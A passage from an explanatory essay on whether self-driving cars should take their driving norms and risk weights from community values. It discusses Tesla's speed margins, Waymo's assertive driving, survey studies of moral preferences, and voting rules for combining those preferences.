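Tesla then made the default more cautious. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported the change in January, and the manual now lists Sloth as the default. But the car keeps whatever profile the driver last selected, so a driver who wants Mad Max has to select it only once.

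The regulator's point about the responsible human does not apply to Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that the robotaxis speed through active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes the evidence as three videos and four incidents, with no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

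### Waymo's assertive cars

Waymo has also made its driverless cars more forceful. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, because cars that are too passive disrupt it. Waymo delivers the changes through regular software updates.

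Ludwick's example is a delivery truck that blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. The law forbids crossing the line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

Bindley also collected reports of less defensible driving. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, and a pedestrian said that one began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. Drossler had heard from a friend about a rolling stop. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, and Waymo said its cars are designed to stop fully. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) goes too far in saying that the company "confirmed these observations". Waymo confirmed that it wanted assertive cars, but Bindley said in an interview published as WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving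 ettiquete?* (2025) that the company was clear that it had not set out to make them bend rules.

It is unclear whether Waymo changed any risk weight, since better predictions of pedestrians' movements could also let its cars pull away sooner. Ludwick did not say that the company had measured how San Franciscans drive and adjusted its software to match.

Following custom makes sense in the case of the delivery truck, because two legal rules conflict and people have found a sensible way to reconcile them. At a stop sign, the rules usually don't conflict. Waymo's school-bus violations showed that even the aim of not obstructing traffic needs limits.

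### Is it safer to drive like everyone else?

The main argument for conforming is that people predict what a car will do from what drivers usually do. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign may be looking for a gap in the cross traffic when that car stops, and run into it. Being too polite can also cause confusion. Bindley recalls that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the human go first.

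Tesla makes a similar argument about speed. When the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, drivers could set a margin of up to 50% over the detected speed limit. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), reports two justifications for the margin. The software may misread the limit and drive too slowly, and a car that strictly obeys the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers exceed it.

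Tesla examined 708 European samples in which FSD exceeded the detected speed limit, and offered the results as evidence that its cars only match the traffic. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding vehicles. This is evidence that the cars conform to traffic, but it doesn't show that they drive safely. A car doing 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone passes the test if everyone around it is also doing 65.

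Traficom objects that speeding is very common in Finland, so it could be just as common with the system in use. The extra speed matters most where people are walking. In a 30 km/h zone, a 50% margin allows 45 km/h, at which the car needs 2.25 times as far to brake as it does at 30 km/h. A norm measured from traffic speeds counts only drivers, so the pedestrians at risk have no part in setting it.

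European regulators pushed Tesla to reduce the margin by which its cars can exceed the speed limit. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, Sweden's transport administration wanted Tesla to remove the ability to exceed limits, France had similar concerns, and Tesla reached a compromise with Germany. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported on 3 November that RDW had approved a cap of 10%. In a 30 km/h zone, this allows 33 km/h and lengthens the braking distance by 21%, compared with 125% under the 50% margin. The margin also resets to zero whenever the car starts, according to the Romanian report *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar*. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) says that member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026.

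The argument from predictability is also weaker than it looks, because people can learn what to expect from a particular kind of car. The pedestrian who complained to Bindley was surprised because he was used to cautious Waymos. A recognisable car that always stops fully may be easier to predict than one that imitates human drivers, especially if the imitation changes with every update. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, but this figure does not separate the assertive software from the polite version before it, so it does not show which version is safer.

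### Detecting that a norm has moved

A company that wanted its cars to follow a norm could apply the basic update rule to regular surveys. For example, it could ask 280 residents each month whether a car should roll through an empty junction. If about half approved, each month's result would have a standard error of about three percentage points.

At a step size of 0.2, the latest survey counts for 20% of the estimate, the previous one for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. At 0.5, the shares are 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

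Now suppose that approval rises by 0.01 a month. The estimate falls behind because it still includes old answers. Each month the norm moves away by d, and the update then closes a fraction a (the step size) of the gap. The lag settles where these two effects balance:

lag = (1 − a) × (lag + d), which gives lag = d × (1 − a)/a

Chance errors in the surveys also make the estimate fluctuate. If each survey has a standard error of s, the estimate's own standard error settles at:

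noise = s × √(a/(2 − a))

The table below gives the results for d = 0.01 and s = 0.03. The last column combines lag and noise as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Step size | Lag | Noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.090 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

With a step size of 0.2, the estimate lags opinion by four months. With 0.5, it lags by only one month, and although it is noisier, its total error is about half as large. If opinion is not changing, there is no lag, and 0.2 is better because its error is 0.010 instead of 0.017. The right step size depends on how fast the norm is changing, which the company is trying to find out.

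Detecting a trend in social norms takes months. The trend shifts survey results by an average of 0.01 a month, while chance alone makes the difference between two surveys vary by about 0.042. After a year, the trend amounts to 0.12, and the usual statistical test would detect it about four times in five. Fitting a line through all the monthly results would shorten the wait to about nine months. An algorithm could then remove the lag by adding the estimated trend to its forecast, but it would overshoot when the trend ended.

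Habits are much easier to track than opinions. If a fleet's cameras recorded 100,000 drivers at stop signs each month, the standard error would be below 0.002, and the latest month's data would be enough without averaging over earlier months. An engineer who preferred the more precise data would follow what drivers do, even if the aim was to follow what residents approve of.

Habits, like knob settings, also respond to penalties, so a fall in rolling stops may only mean that there are more police patrols.

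Engineers should enter changes in the law directly instead of having the car learn them from traffic, which would take too long. Suppose a city lowers a speed limit from 30 to 20 mph and every driver obeys from the first day. A car that learned its speed from traffic, with monthly updates and a step size of 0.2, would still be aiming for about 23 mph after five months.

### Crossing into another community

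Some calibration by country already exists. Tesla's manual says that FSD must adapt over time to each country's driving behaviour, and tells drivers in new markets to be extra attentive in the meantime. EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) reports that RDW has noted that the American and European versions run different software. InsideEVs' *Tesla’s FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet* relays riders' reports that the European version has a maximum speed and a margin instead of the profiles from Sloth to Mad Max. At least some of these differences come from regulators' demands, such as the 10% cap, rather than from measurements of what Europeans consider right.

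Calibrating cars town by town would be harder because each town would provide few answers. One remedy is to combine a town's answers with data from its region, as Kim and colleagues' model combines a person's answers with data from their group. Suppose that 60% of 50 people surveyed in a town approve of rolling stops, the regional average is 40%, and towns typically differ from that average by five points. The best estimate for the town is then about 47%, so a car that followed majority opinion would come to a full stop there, even though most of the people surveyed approve of rolling.

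How a car should respond to a different norm at the town line depends on the norm's purpose. Some norms, such as which side of the road to drive on or who goes first at a four-way stop, are useful mainly because everybody nearby follows the same one. The car should adopt the local version of these norms all at once, because a gradual switch from driving on the left to driving on the right would put it in the middle of the road.

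Norms about how much danger to impose on others are different. Suppose that drivers in one town pass cyclists at one metre and drivers in the next town leave a metre and a half. A cyclist in the first town is just as easily hurt, and may well live in the second. The drivers' habit shows what cyclists there have to put up with, which is a poor reason for a self-driving car to pass half a metre closer when it enters the first town.

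The car could keep the wider distance in both towns, though this would cause some delay where the road is too narrow to pass. But a policy of always following the most protective community would let one town decide for all its neighbours. If that town wanted three metres, cars could hardly overtake cyclists on many ordinary roads.

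## Are moral preferences steady and shared enough to track?

A car can follow a town's views on passing cyclists only if those views last from one survey to the next. If people answer the same question differently a week later without having changed their minds, a car that updates on their answers is responding to noise. Answers can also shift because the researchers reworded the question or because different people replied.

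### Asking the same people again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), and rated it again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names in between to make the stories harder to recognise.

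On average, 14% of participants switched from one side of the scale to the other on a given dilemma, ranging from 8% for the steadiest dilemma to 20% for the least steady. About another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. The switching was spread across many people, with 54% of participants changing sides on at least one dilemma.

If people changed their minds after reflection, a car that tracks values should follow them. To test whether this explained the switches, the researchers gave 241 of the participants the dilemmas a third time. A considered change should last, but people who had switched sides between the first two rounds were more likely than others to switch between the second and third. Only about 19% of the original switches came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind. Both results suggest that most of the switching was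 wavering.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied wavering in more detail in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In two studies, participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, choosing which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and, in the second study, their time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 choices, including six pairs of patients that were repeated in every session with their layout shuffled. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

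People repeated their usual choice about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everybody agreed, but departed from it 10% to 14% of the time on pairs that divided the group (the paper's abstract gives 10% to 18%). Only five of the 52 people in the second study made the same choice every time on every repeated pair.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14%. Someone who picks patient A 16 times out of 20 departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, but two of their answers chosen at random will differ about 34% of the time. Judging by the spread of results in the second study, two answers from the same participant on a divisive pair would differ roughly one time in five.

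Carelessness is probably not the main cause, because the unusual answers took longer (a median of 8 seconds, against 6 for the three divisive pairs). People wavered most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. This makes weights harder to estimate, because close choices are the most informative. For example, a choice between a scratch and a death reveals almost nothing about whether someone's passenger weight is 0.6 or 0.7.

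Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The 80% figure understates how consistent people are, because 60 answers are too few to recover a person's rule exactly. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, the models from different sessions still matched on only 89% of pairs. So perhaps half of the apparent inconsistency comes from the fitting.

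### From kidneys to cars

Boerstler and colleagues warn that results might be very different for other kinds of moral choice, including those about self-driving cars. Their samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake. It would be wrong to treat 10% to 14% as the rate at which people change their minds about driving.

The pattern is more likely to carry over to driving than the rate. People will probably give steady answers about whether a car may hit a pedestrian to avoid a scratch, and less steady answers about whether it should move 20 centimetres closer to a truck to give a cyclist more room. Since everyday driving consists largely of small trade-offs, answers about it could be less stable than answers about who should get a kidney. But people have more experience of driving than of allocating kidneys, which might make their answers about driving steadier.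 Gros and colleagues repeated one choice in their Dutch survey to check consistency, but they did so within the same questionnaire, so the check cannot show whether answers stay the same a week later.

### A third option

The wording of a question can change the answers far more than a week's delay does. The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group would die, so they had no direct way to say that age or sex shouldn't matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. One version forced a choice, such as saving men or saving women, while the other added the option of treating both groups equally.

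Under the forced choice, 87.7% of people chose to save women over men. With the third option available, 97.9% chose equal treatment. A preference model would give sex a large weight if fitted to the first set of answers and almost none if fitted to the second. In another of their studies, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred allowing a car on the road that considered only factors such as the number of people in danger to allowing one that also considered age, sex and status.

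In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defend the Moral Machine's method. They point out that in Bigman and Gray's question, the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third, which makes equal treatment sound more attractive. One could as accurately describe that option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%).

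Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after judging 13 dilemmas, used sliders to say how much each factor should count. Most people still favoured the young, larger groups, humans over pets, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. For sex, fitness and social status, the most common answer was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment, although the same visitors had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas.

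However, each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own forced choices, so someone who wanted age to count for nothing had to move the age slider to the midpoint. People often adjust too little from a starting point, which would have preserved some of the forced-choice result. This can't be the whole explanation, since visitors did move the status slider to the midpoint.

Sex, fitness and status should therefore count for little or nothing, on the evidence of both research groups. The real dispute is about age. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced "treat equally" with specific instructions that ignore personal features, such as staying on course or choosing at random. Support for ignoring age then fell below half:

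| Third option offered | Share who chose it for young against old |
|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray) | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% |

Paulo and colleagues surveyed only 102 people, and differences between the samples may explain part of the fall. But they are right that "treat equally" does not tell a car what to do. If a woman and a man are both in its path and it can avoid only one of them, a weight of zero on sex leaves the two options tied. Unless a survey also asks how to break the tie, engineers have to decide. Their participants preferred staying on course (76% chose it when it was the third option) to choosing at random (67%) or alternating (61%).

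The problem extends beyond cars. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants in which the act people judged more moral could change with how the researchers asked. If a manufacturer used forced choices one year and added a third option the next, it would record a collapse in the preference for saving women, even if nobody had changed their mind. It could avoid this by keeping the question the same. If it had to change the question, it could give the old and new versions to random halves of the same sample and measure the difference.

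### Drawings and animations

Pictures, as well as wording, may affect people's answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed traffic scenes to 103 people as simple drawings and to 101 others as 3D animations. The participants, mostly students, also read a description of each scene and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to the car's decision.

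In scenes with little danger, the average rating for avoiding damage to the car was 3.81 with drawings and 3.11 with animations. In dangerous scenes, the average rating for a pedestrian's responsibility for causing the danger was 3.12 with drawings and 3.55 with animations. The researchers describe the animation group as more utilitarian. The lower concern for the car fits that description, but giving more weight to who caused the danger is not obviously utilitarian.

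Animation may also make ordinary traffic look dangerous. Among people shown a scene designed to be non-critical, 60% of those who saw drawings recognised it as non-critical, compared with 50% of those who saw animations. This matters because people's priorities depend on how dangerous they think a situation is. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, found that ratings for physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car all differed between critical and non-critical scenes.

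But the researchers surveyed the two groups about a year apart, so the study cannot show whether the differences came from the animations, from changed attitudes during that year or from the particular students who signed up. No group saw text alone. The text-only survey behind the ethical goal function cannot substitute for that missing group, because it asked for choices instead of ratings.

### Three clusters of countries

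Even steady preferences may not be shared. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) grouped 130 countries by how similar their respondents' average choices were and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence.

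The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Western, and much stronger in the Southern. The preference for sparing people of higher status varied in the same way. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. But all three clusters had a similarly weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and a similarly moderate one for sparing people who were crossing legally.

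A single worldwide weight for age would therefore misrepresent at least one cluster. The case against a worldwide weight for passengers is weaker, because their treatment is one of the few things the clusters agree on. The differences over age also come from forced choices and might shrink if people everywhere could choose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray tested that option only in the United States and Britain.

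Clusters can also hide disagreement within countries, because a clustering algorithm compares national averages. In a goal-function survey on a single Dutch campus, Gros and colleagues found little agreement over the choices (an alpha of 0.29).

Differences between countries also make it hard for a car to learn from preferences over time, because the average can change when the mix of respondents changes. Suppose that people in one country give a weight of 0.2 to sparing the young and people in another give it 0.8. If 90% of a website's visitors come from the first country, the average is 0.26. If the site then becomes popular in the second country and the first country's share falls to 60%, the average rises to 0.44. A company tracking this average would see what looked like a large change in values, although no individual's view had changed.

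### Telling change from wavering

To measure how values change, researchers would have to ask the same population the same questions about self-driving cars at two dates, months or years apart. None of these surveys did so. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong covered about two weeks and did not ask about cars. Gros and colleagues surveyed two groups a year apart, but the format also changed between them. It is therefore unknown how much these values really change, or how often a car would need an update to keep up.

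A study could still track a community's moral preferences even if many individuals waver. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents say a car should give cyclists more room even if this puts its passengers at slightly more risk. If 140 residents switch sides a week later, 70 in each direction, the total is still 600. Chance would usually make the switches slightly unequal, but the total would typically move by only about 12 people, or 1.2 percentage points. With a new random sample of 1,000 people each time, it would typically move by 2.2 points, so asking the same people again is more precise.

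Now suppose that after a year, 110 people have switched to yes and 70 to no. Support has risen by four points, about three times what chance would typically produce. The useful figure is the difference between the two groups. A company that instead counted everyone who had switched would find 180 people, hardly more than the 140 who switched in a single week, and might miss the change.

This calculation assumes that people waver independently. If the news reports a fatal crash just before the second survey, many people may shift their answers in the same direction and later shift back. A third survey some months later would help separate a temporary reaction from a lasting change, as the third round did for Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong. But repeated surveys lose participants. Only 29 of the 82 people who joined Boerstler and colleagues' second study gave all the answers requested, and those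 who stay may differ from those who leave.

When a car has personal settings, its owner's inconsistent answers cannot average out across many people. If the owner answers a close question differently on Tuesday than on Monday, a car that updates after every answer could change its behaviour overnight.

### The average or the median?

Even a perfect survey would not settle how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose one group wants a passenger weight of 0.5 and another wants 0.7. In the earlier example of the passenger and the pedestrian, the car swerves if the weight is below 9/14, or about 0.643, and goes straight if it is above, so the two groups' weights lead to different actions.

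A manufacturer could use the median, which is the weight of the person in the middle when everyone is lined up from lowest to highest. The median jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 as soon as the second group makes up more than half of the population. Alternatively, it could use the average, as Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system does. If the second group's share is p, the average is

0.5(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.5 + 0.2p

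This reaches 9/14 when p is 5/7, or about 71%.

| Share who want 0.7 | Median | Car's choice | Average | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | Swerve | 0.58 | Swerve |
| 55% | 0.7 | Go straight | 0.61 | Swerve |
| 70% | 0.7 | Go straight | 0.64 | Swerve |
| 75% | 0.7 | Go straight | 0.65 | Go straight |

If the second group starts at 40% and grows by two points a year, a car that uses the median changes its choice after five years, and one that uses the average changes after nearly 16. For more than a decade, two manufacturers with the same survey data, one using the median and the other the average, would sell cars that make opposite choices about who faces death, and both could truthfully say that their cars reflect the public's values.

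Under either rule, chance errors in the surveys can make the car's choice switch back and forth from one update to the next. If the second group's true share is 51%, the measured share will fall below half in more than a third of surveys with 280 respondents. A car that uses the median will change its choice each time the measured share crosses 50%. A car that uses the average will have the same problem when the true share is near 71%.

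The average is also easier to manipulate. If everyone in the second group asks for a weight of 1 instead of the 0.7 they want, the average becomes 0.5 + 0.5p, and the car goes straight once the group reaches 29% of the population. Under the median, they gain nothing by exaggerating, because moving from 0.7 to 1 leaves them on the same side of the middle.

When people disagree about only one weight, using the median also gives most of them the choice they would have made. If more than half want a weight above 9/14, the median is above 9/14 too, and the car goes straight. Whether a majority should have the final say is a moral question. A group that wants 0.5 has no more influence on the median at 45% of the population than at 5%, while each person who joins it moves the average towards 0.5.

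## Should community values set the weights at all?

Knowing how people want self-driving cars to spread risk does not establish that the cars should spread it that way. Suppose a manufacturer knew exactly what every resident of a city thought about the question. Suppose also that their views were stable and did not depend on how the question was worded, and that the residents had agreed on a way to combine them. The manufacturer could then set its cars' weights to match, but it would still need a reason to do so.

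### A say for the people at risk

Pedestrians and cyclists do not choose the software in the cars around them. If people exposed to a risk should have a say in how it is distributed, and a car's weights affect that distribution, then the public should have a say in the weights.

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, builds a framework for regulation on this idea. Engineers often keep a "human in the loop", an operator who watches an automated system and steps in when it goes wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot. That is enough when everybody wants the same thing, such as a safe landing. But software that drives millions of cars can make some people safer at the expense of others. Rahwan, who helped create the Moral Machine, therefore wants society in the loop as well. Society would have to agree on which rights the software must respect, which trade-offs it may make between values,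 and which groups gain or lose. He compares this to a social contract, the idea that a government's power is legitimate because the governed consent to it.

Residents can have a say without setting the weights directly. They influence speed limits through the officials they elect, for example, and cities don't recalculate those limits from monthly surveys. Rahwan largely agrees, and expects society in the loop to resemble public feedback on legislation more than feedback on frequent small decisions. He also sees merit in the journalist Walter Lippmann's argument, made in the 1920s, that ordinary people cannot know enough to settle technical policy and should mainly act as a check on those in power. But he responds that the public also shapes values, which experts cannot dictate. Residents are as well placed as anyone to judge how much delay is worth accepting for a cyclist's safety, though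 they may be poor judges of braking distances.

The people consulted about the weights must be the same people the cars put at risk. A survey of a city's adults leaves out its children and the commuters who cycle in from elsewhere.

### Weights that outlast their reasons

A car sold this year may still be on the road in 15 years. Values change in that time, so a car with fixed weights could end up acting on one company's views from years earlier. *Design for value change* (2018), by the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel, raises the general problem and proposes a classification of value changes and technical features for dealing with them.

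Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, a commentary that van de Poel co-wrote, distinguish five kinds of change:

- A new value emerges, as sustainability did in the 20th century.
- A value becomes relevant to a technology, as health did to wind turbines when studies linked their noise to health problems.
- Values change in priority. Car designers first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, then gradually paid more attention to pedestrians and cyclists.
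- A value changes in meaning. People once understood privacy mainly as a room of one's own and now often understand it as control over data.
- The detailed requirements behind a value change, as when the European Union outlawed battery cages to protect animal welfare.

Updating risk weights can change the priority of the considerations that engineers started with, but it can't add new considerations. If people came to believe that cars should not frighten cyclists, even when the risk of injury is tiny, a planner with no term for fear would have no weight to adjust. Engineers would have to add the term.

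A manufacturer can also revise its weights without following public opinion, by reviewing them every few years. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe another option they call value robustness. Designers list several sets of values that people might come to hold, then choose the design that does best on average across them.

The example of the car between the truck and the cyclist shows how this works. Near the truck, the average risk was 4 in a million and the difference between the passenger's risk and the cyclist's was 0. Near the cyclist, the average was 3.5 and the difference was 5. Suppose a position in between has an average of 3.6 and a difference of 1, and the designers don't know whether people will want an equality weight of 0 or 0.5.

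| Position | Cost at equality weight 0 | Cost at equality weight 0.5 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the truck | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| In between | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.85 |
| Near the cyclist | 3.5 | 6.0 | 4.75 |

The position in between is never the best but always close to it, so a change in values would matter little. This only works where a compromise exists, and a car that must either swerve or go straight has none. The designers also have to decide which sets of values to include, and adding one that nobody will ever hold could change the result.

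Some change in values seems likely. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, point out that people now compare self-driving cars with error-prone human drivers. Once human drivers are rare, the remaining crashes will get more attention, and programming that was acceptable in 2023 may not be in 2033.

### Cars that people will accept

The practical objection to a mandatory ethics setting also supports following public morality in general. Self-driving cars can save lives only if people use them, and people may refuse cars whose ethics they reject. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out* calls this refusal the "ethical opt-out" and argues that even the best moral program would do no good if people's preferences kept them from adopting it.

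How far a manufacturer should compromise depends on how many people would refuse to use impartial cars. Suppose these cars would prevent 100 deaths a year if everyone used them, and everyone would use a less impartial design, which would prevent 80. If the deaths prevented are proportional to the number of users, the impartial design saves more lives as long as more than 80% of people use it, but nobody knows what percentage would.

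The argument also favours passengers, since pedestrians have no part in the sale. Communities have some power to correct this. Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, warn that if cars always protected their passengers, whole communities might refuse to allow them on their streets. But banning the cars is harder than declining to buy one, because a ban takes political organisation.

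A deeper problem is that the argument treats buyers' preferences as obstacles to saving lives, whether or not those preferences are decent. If buyers refused any car that protected pedestrians equally in rich and poor districts, the argument would favour giving in to them whenever that saved enough lives. A government could instead use the same survey data to find where it needs to explain its rules better. The Moral Machine researchers recommended only that policymakers be aware of public preferences, even if they do not follow them.

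### Keeping the weights correctable

Because nobody can be certain which weights are morally right, it is safer to keep them open to change so that people can correct mistakes.

This is a good reason to make cars correctable, but not yet a reason to make them follow public opinion. A car is correctable if engineers can replace its weights in a software update, even if nobody surveys the public. Following opinion improves on this only if changes in opinion tend to correct mistakes.

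Suppose there is a 70% chance that a car's choice is right, and then a majority turns against it. If majorities turn against 60% of wrong choices and only 20% of right ones, the chance that the choice is wrong rises from 30% to 56%, so the car should switch. But if majorities turn against right and wrong choices equally often, the chance stays at 30%, and following the majority would replace a right choice with a wrong one 70% of the time.

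The argument from moral uncertainty for letting community values set the weights depends on how well the public detects moral mistakes. A survey cannot measure this, because researchers would need to know independently which choices were mistaken.

### From what people prefer to what is right

Roff's objection to dilemma surveys also applies to learned weights. A preference can be mistaken, so a survey of preferences cannot by itself show that a weight is right. Paulo and colleagues report that the philosopher John Harris made a blunter attack on the Moral Machine in 2020, comparing it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

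LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that using trolley-style problems to validate a car's decisions misapplies these thought experiments and misunderstands their purpose. Philosophers often use such cases in pairs. For example, many people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The contrast suggests that some difference between the cases matters morally, but it does not show how much the difference matters, which is the information a planner needs.

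Paulo and colleagues reply that Harris's comparison with the shape of the Earth assumes that moral questions have answers that do not depend on what anyone believes. Moral relativists deny this and hold that people's beliefs are directly relevant to what is right. But under relativism, if a town's approval made it right to squeeze past cyclists, the cyclists could complain that they disliked it but not that the town was wrong.

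A better reply is that giving philosophers control of the weights instead would also need a justification if their intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Paulo and colleagues cite research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes moral judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of the cases.

The objection also matters less if nobody claims that the public's weights are correct. A council can set a speed limit of 20 mph without knowing the morally correct speed, as long as it has the authority to decide. That authority depends largely on whether it used a fair procedure.

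### When the majority always wins

A fair procedure should give minorities some influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examined whether the averaging in Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system does so.

They imagine a population of two groups, with complete agreement inside each group. A group's weights form an arrow, and the car follows the average of the two arrows, counting each in proportion to the group's size. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree about which of two outcomes is better. At 90 degrees, they disagree about half of all pairs. When they do disagree, the minority gets its way in this share of cases:

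share won by the minority = angle between the car's arrow and the majority's / angle between the two groups' arrows

For a minority of 30%, the model gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority wins less than its 30% share, and its position is worst when the disagreement is greatest.

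If people misreport their preferences, the minority may lose everything. Suppose the arrows are at right angles and the minority reports honestly. The majority can report an arrow turned about 25 degrees further away from the minority's. The sideways pulls then cancel, and the average points in the direction the majority actually prefers. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. They also proved that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could gain by changing its report. When the groups are nearly equal in size and almost directly opposed, no stable outcome exists.

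The model exaggerates how easily people could do this with dilemmas, because it lets them report their weights directly. Moral Machine respondents would have to distort their answers in just the right way. Feffer and colleagues also give every person's arrow the same length, which leaves out the extra influence that consistent voters have in Noothigattu and colleagues' system. A very consistent minority could therefore win more often than the table suggests.

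If the car instead uses the median of each weight, the majority in this model wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Another method picks one person at random and uses that person's weights. A minority of 30% then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. But a single draw for a whole fleet could give every car the weights of someone with appalling views, while a separate draw for each car would make identical cars behave differently.

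A minority also probably should not always win its proportional share of disputes. If 30% of people want cars to save the rich first, they should win none, but if the 30% are cyclists who object to facing extra danger so that drivers can save time, perhaps they should win all of them. In the earlier example of a city with a million car users and 200,000 cyclists, the cyclists would lose by five to one if everyone voted for their own safety. Whether that is unjust depends on what the cyclists are asking for, which no method of counting votes takes into account.

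### What a vote may not take away

People have some rights regardless of what others prefer, so the public has no authority to choose weights that would violate those rights. A weight that made people of one race count for less would be wrong even if 99% of residents supported it.

Harris uses two English cases to argue that decisions about killing innocent people belong to the law. In 1884, a court ruled that shipwrecked sailors had committed murder when they killed and ate their cabin boy to survive. More than a century later, judges went through a complicated legal process before allowing surgeons to separate conjoined twins, an operation that killed the weaker one. Harris thinks it naive to settle such matters in advance when programming a car.

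Paulo and colleagues reply that these cases concerned individual emergencies, while a regulator has to write a general rule for situations that will recur. If the regulator waits for a court to consider each case, the car will already have acted. They add that in a democracy, a majority's preference may become law unless it violates constitutional rights, so calling a preference immoral merely because it conflicts with present law is circular.

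Rights still limit how the weights can be set, as Paulo and colleagues accept, but they leave many weights open. Every position in the lane puts somebody at slight risk, so a right against all risk would forbid driving. A right not to face more than a certain level of risk is more plausible, and it would work like the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. Below that level, two cars could treat a cyclist quite differently without violating her rights. Some legislatures also exclude particular considerations, as Germany's does with personal characteristics.

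### A poll is not a debate

Democratic decisions get part of their authority from debate, in which people hear each other's reasons and can change their minds before deciding. An opinion poll adds up answers without debate, so matching a car's weights to a poll does not make the weights democratic.

In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the philosopher Hubert Etienne describes theories of computational social choice, which use algorithms to combine people's preferences, as a great danger to democracies. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he objects that the Moral Machine began as a description of people's beliefs and then inspired proposals to automate decisions by what amounts to a public vote. Harris considers the answers from the Moral Machine's visitors ill-informed and thoughtless. In his view, real public morality develops slowly, through history, literature and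 personal experience.

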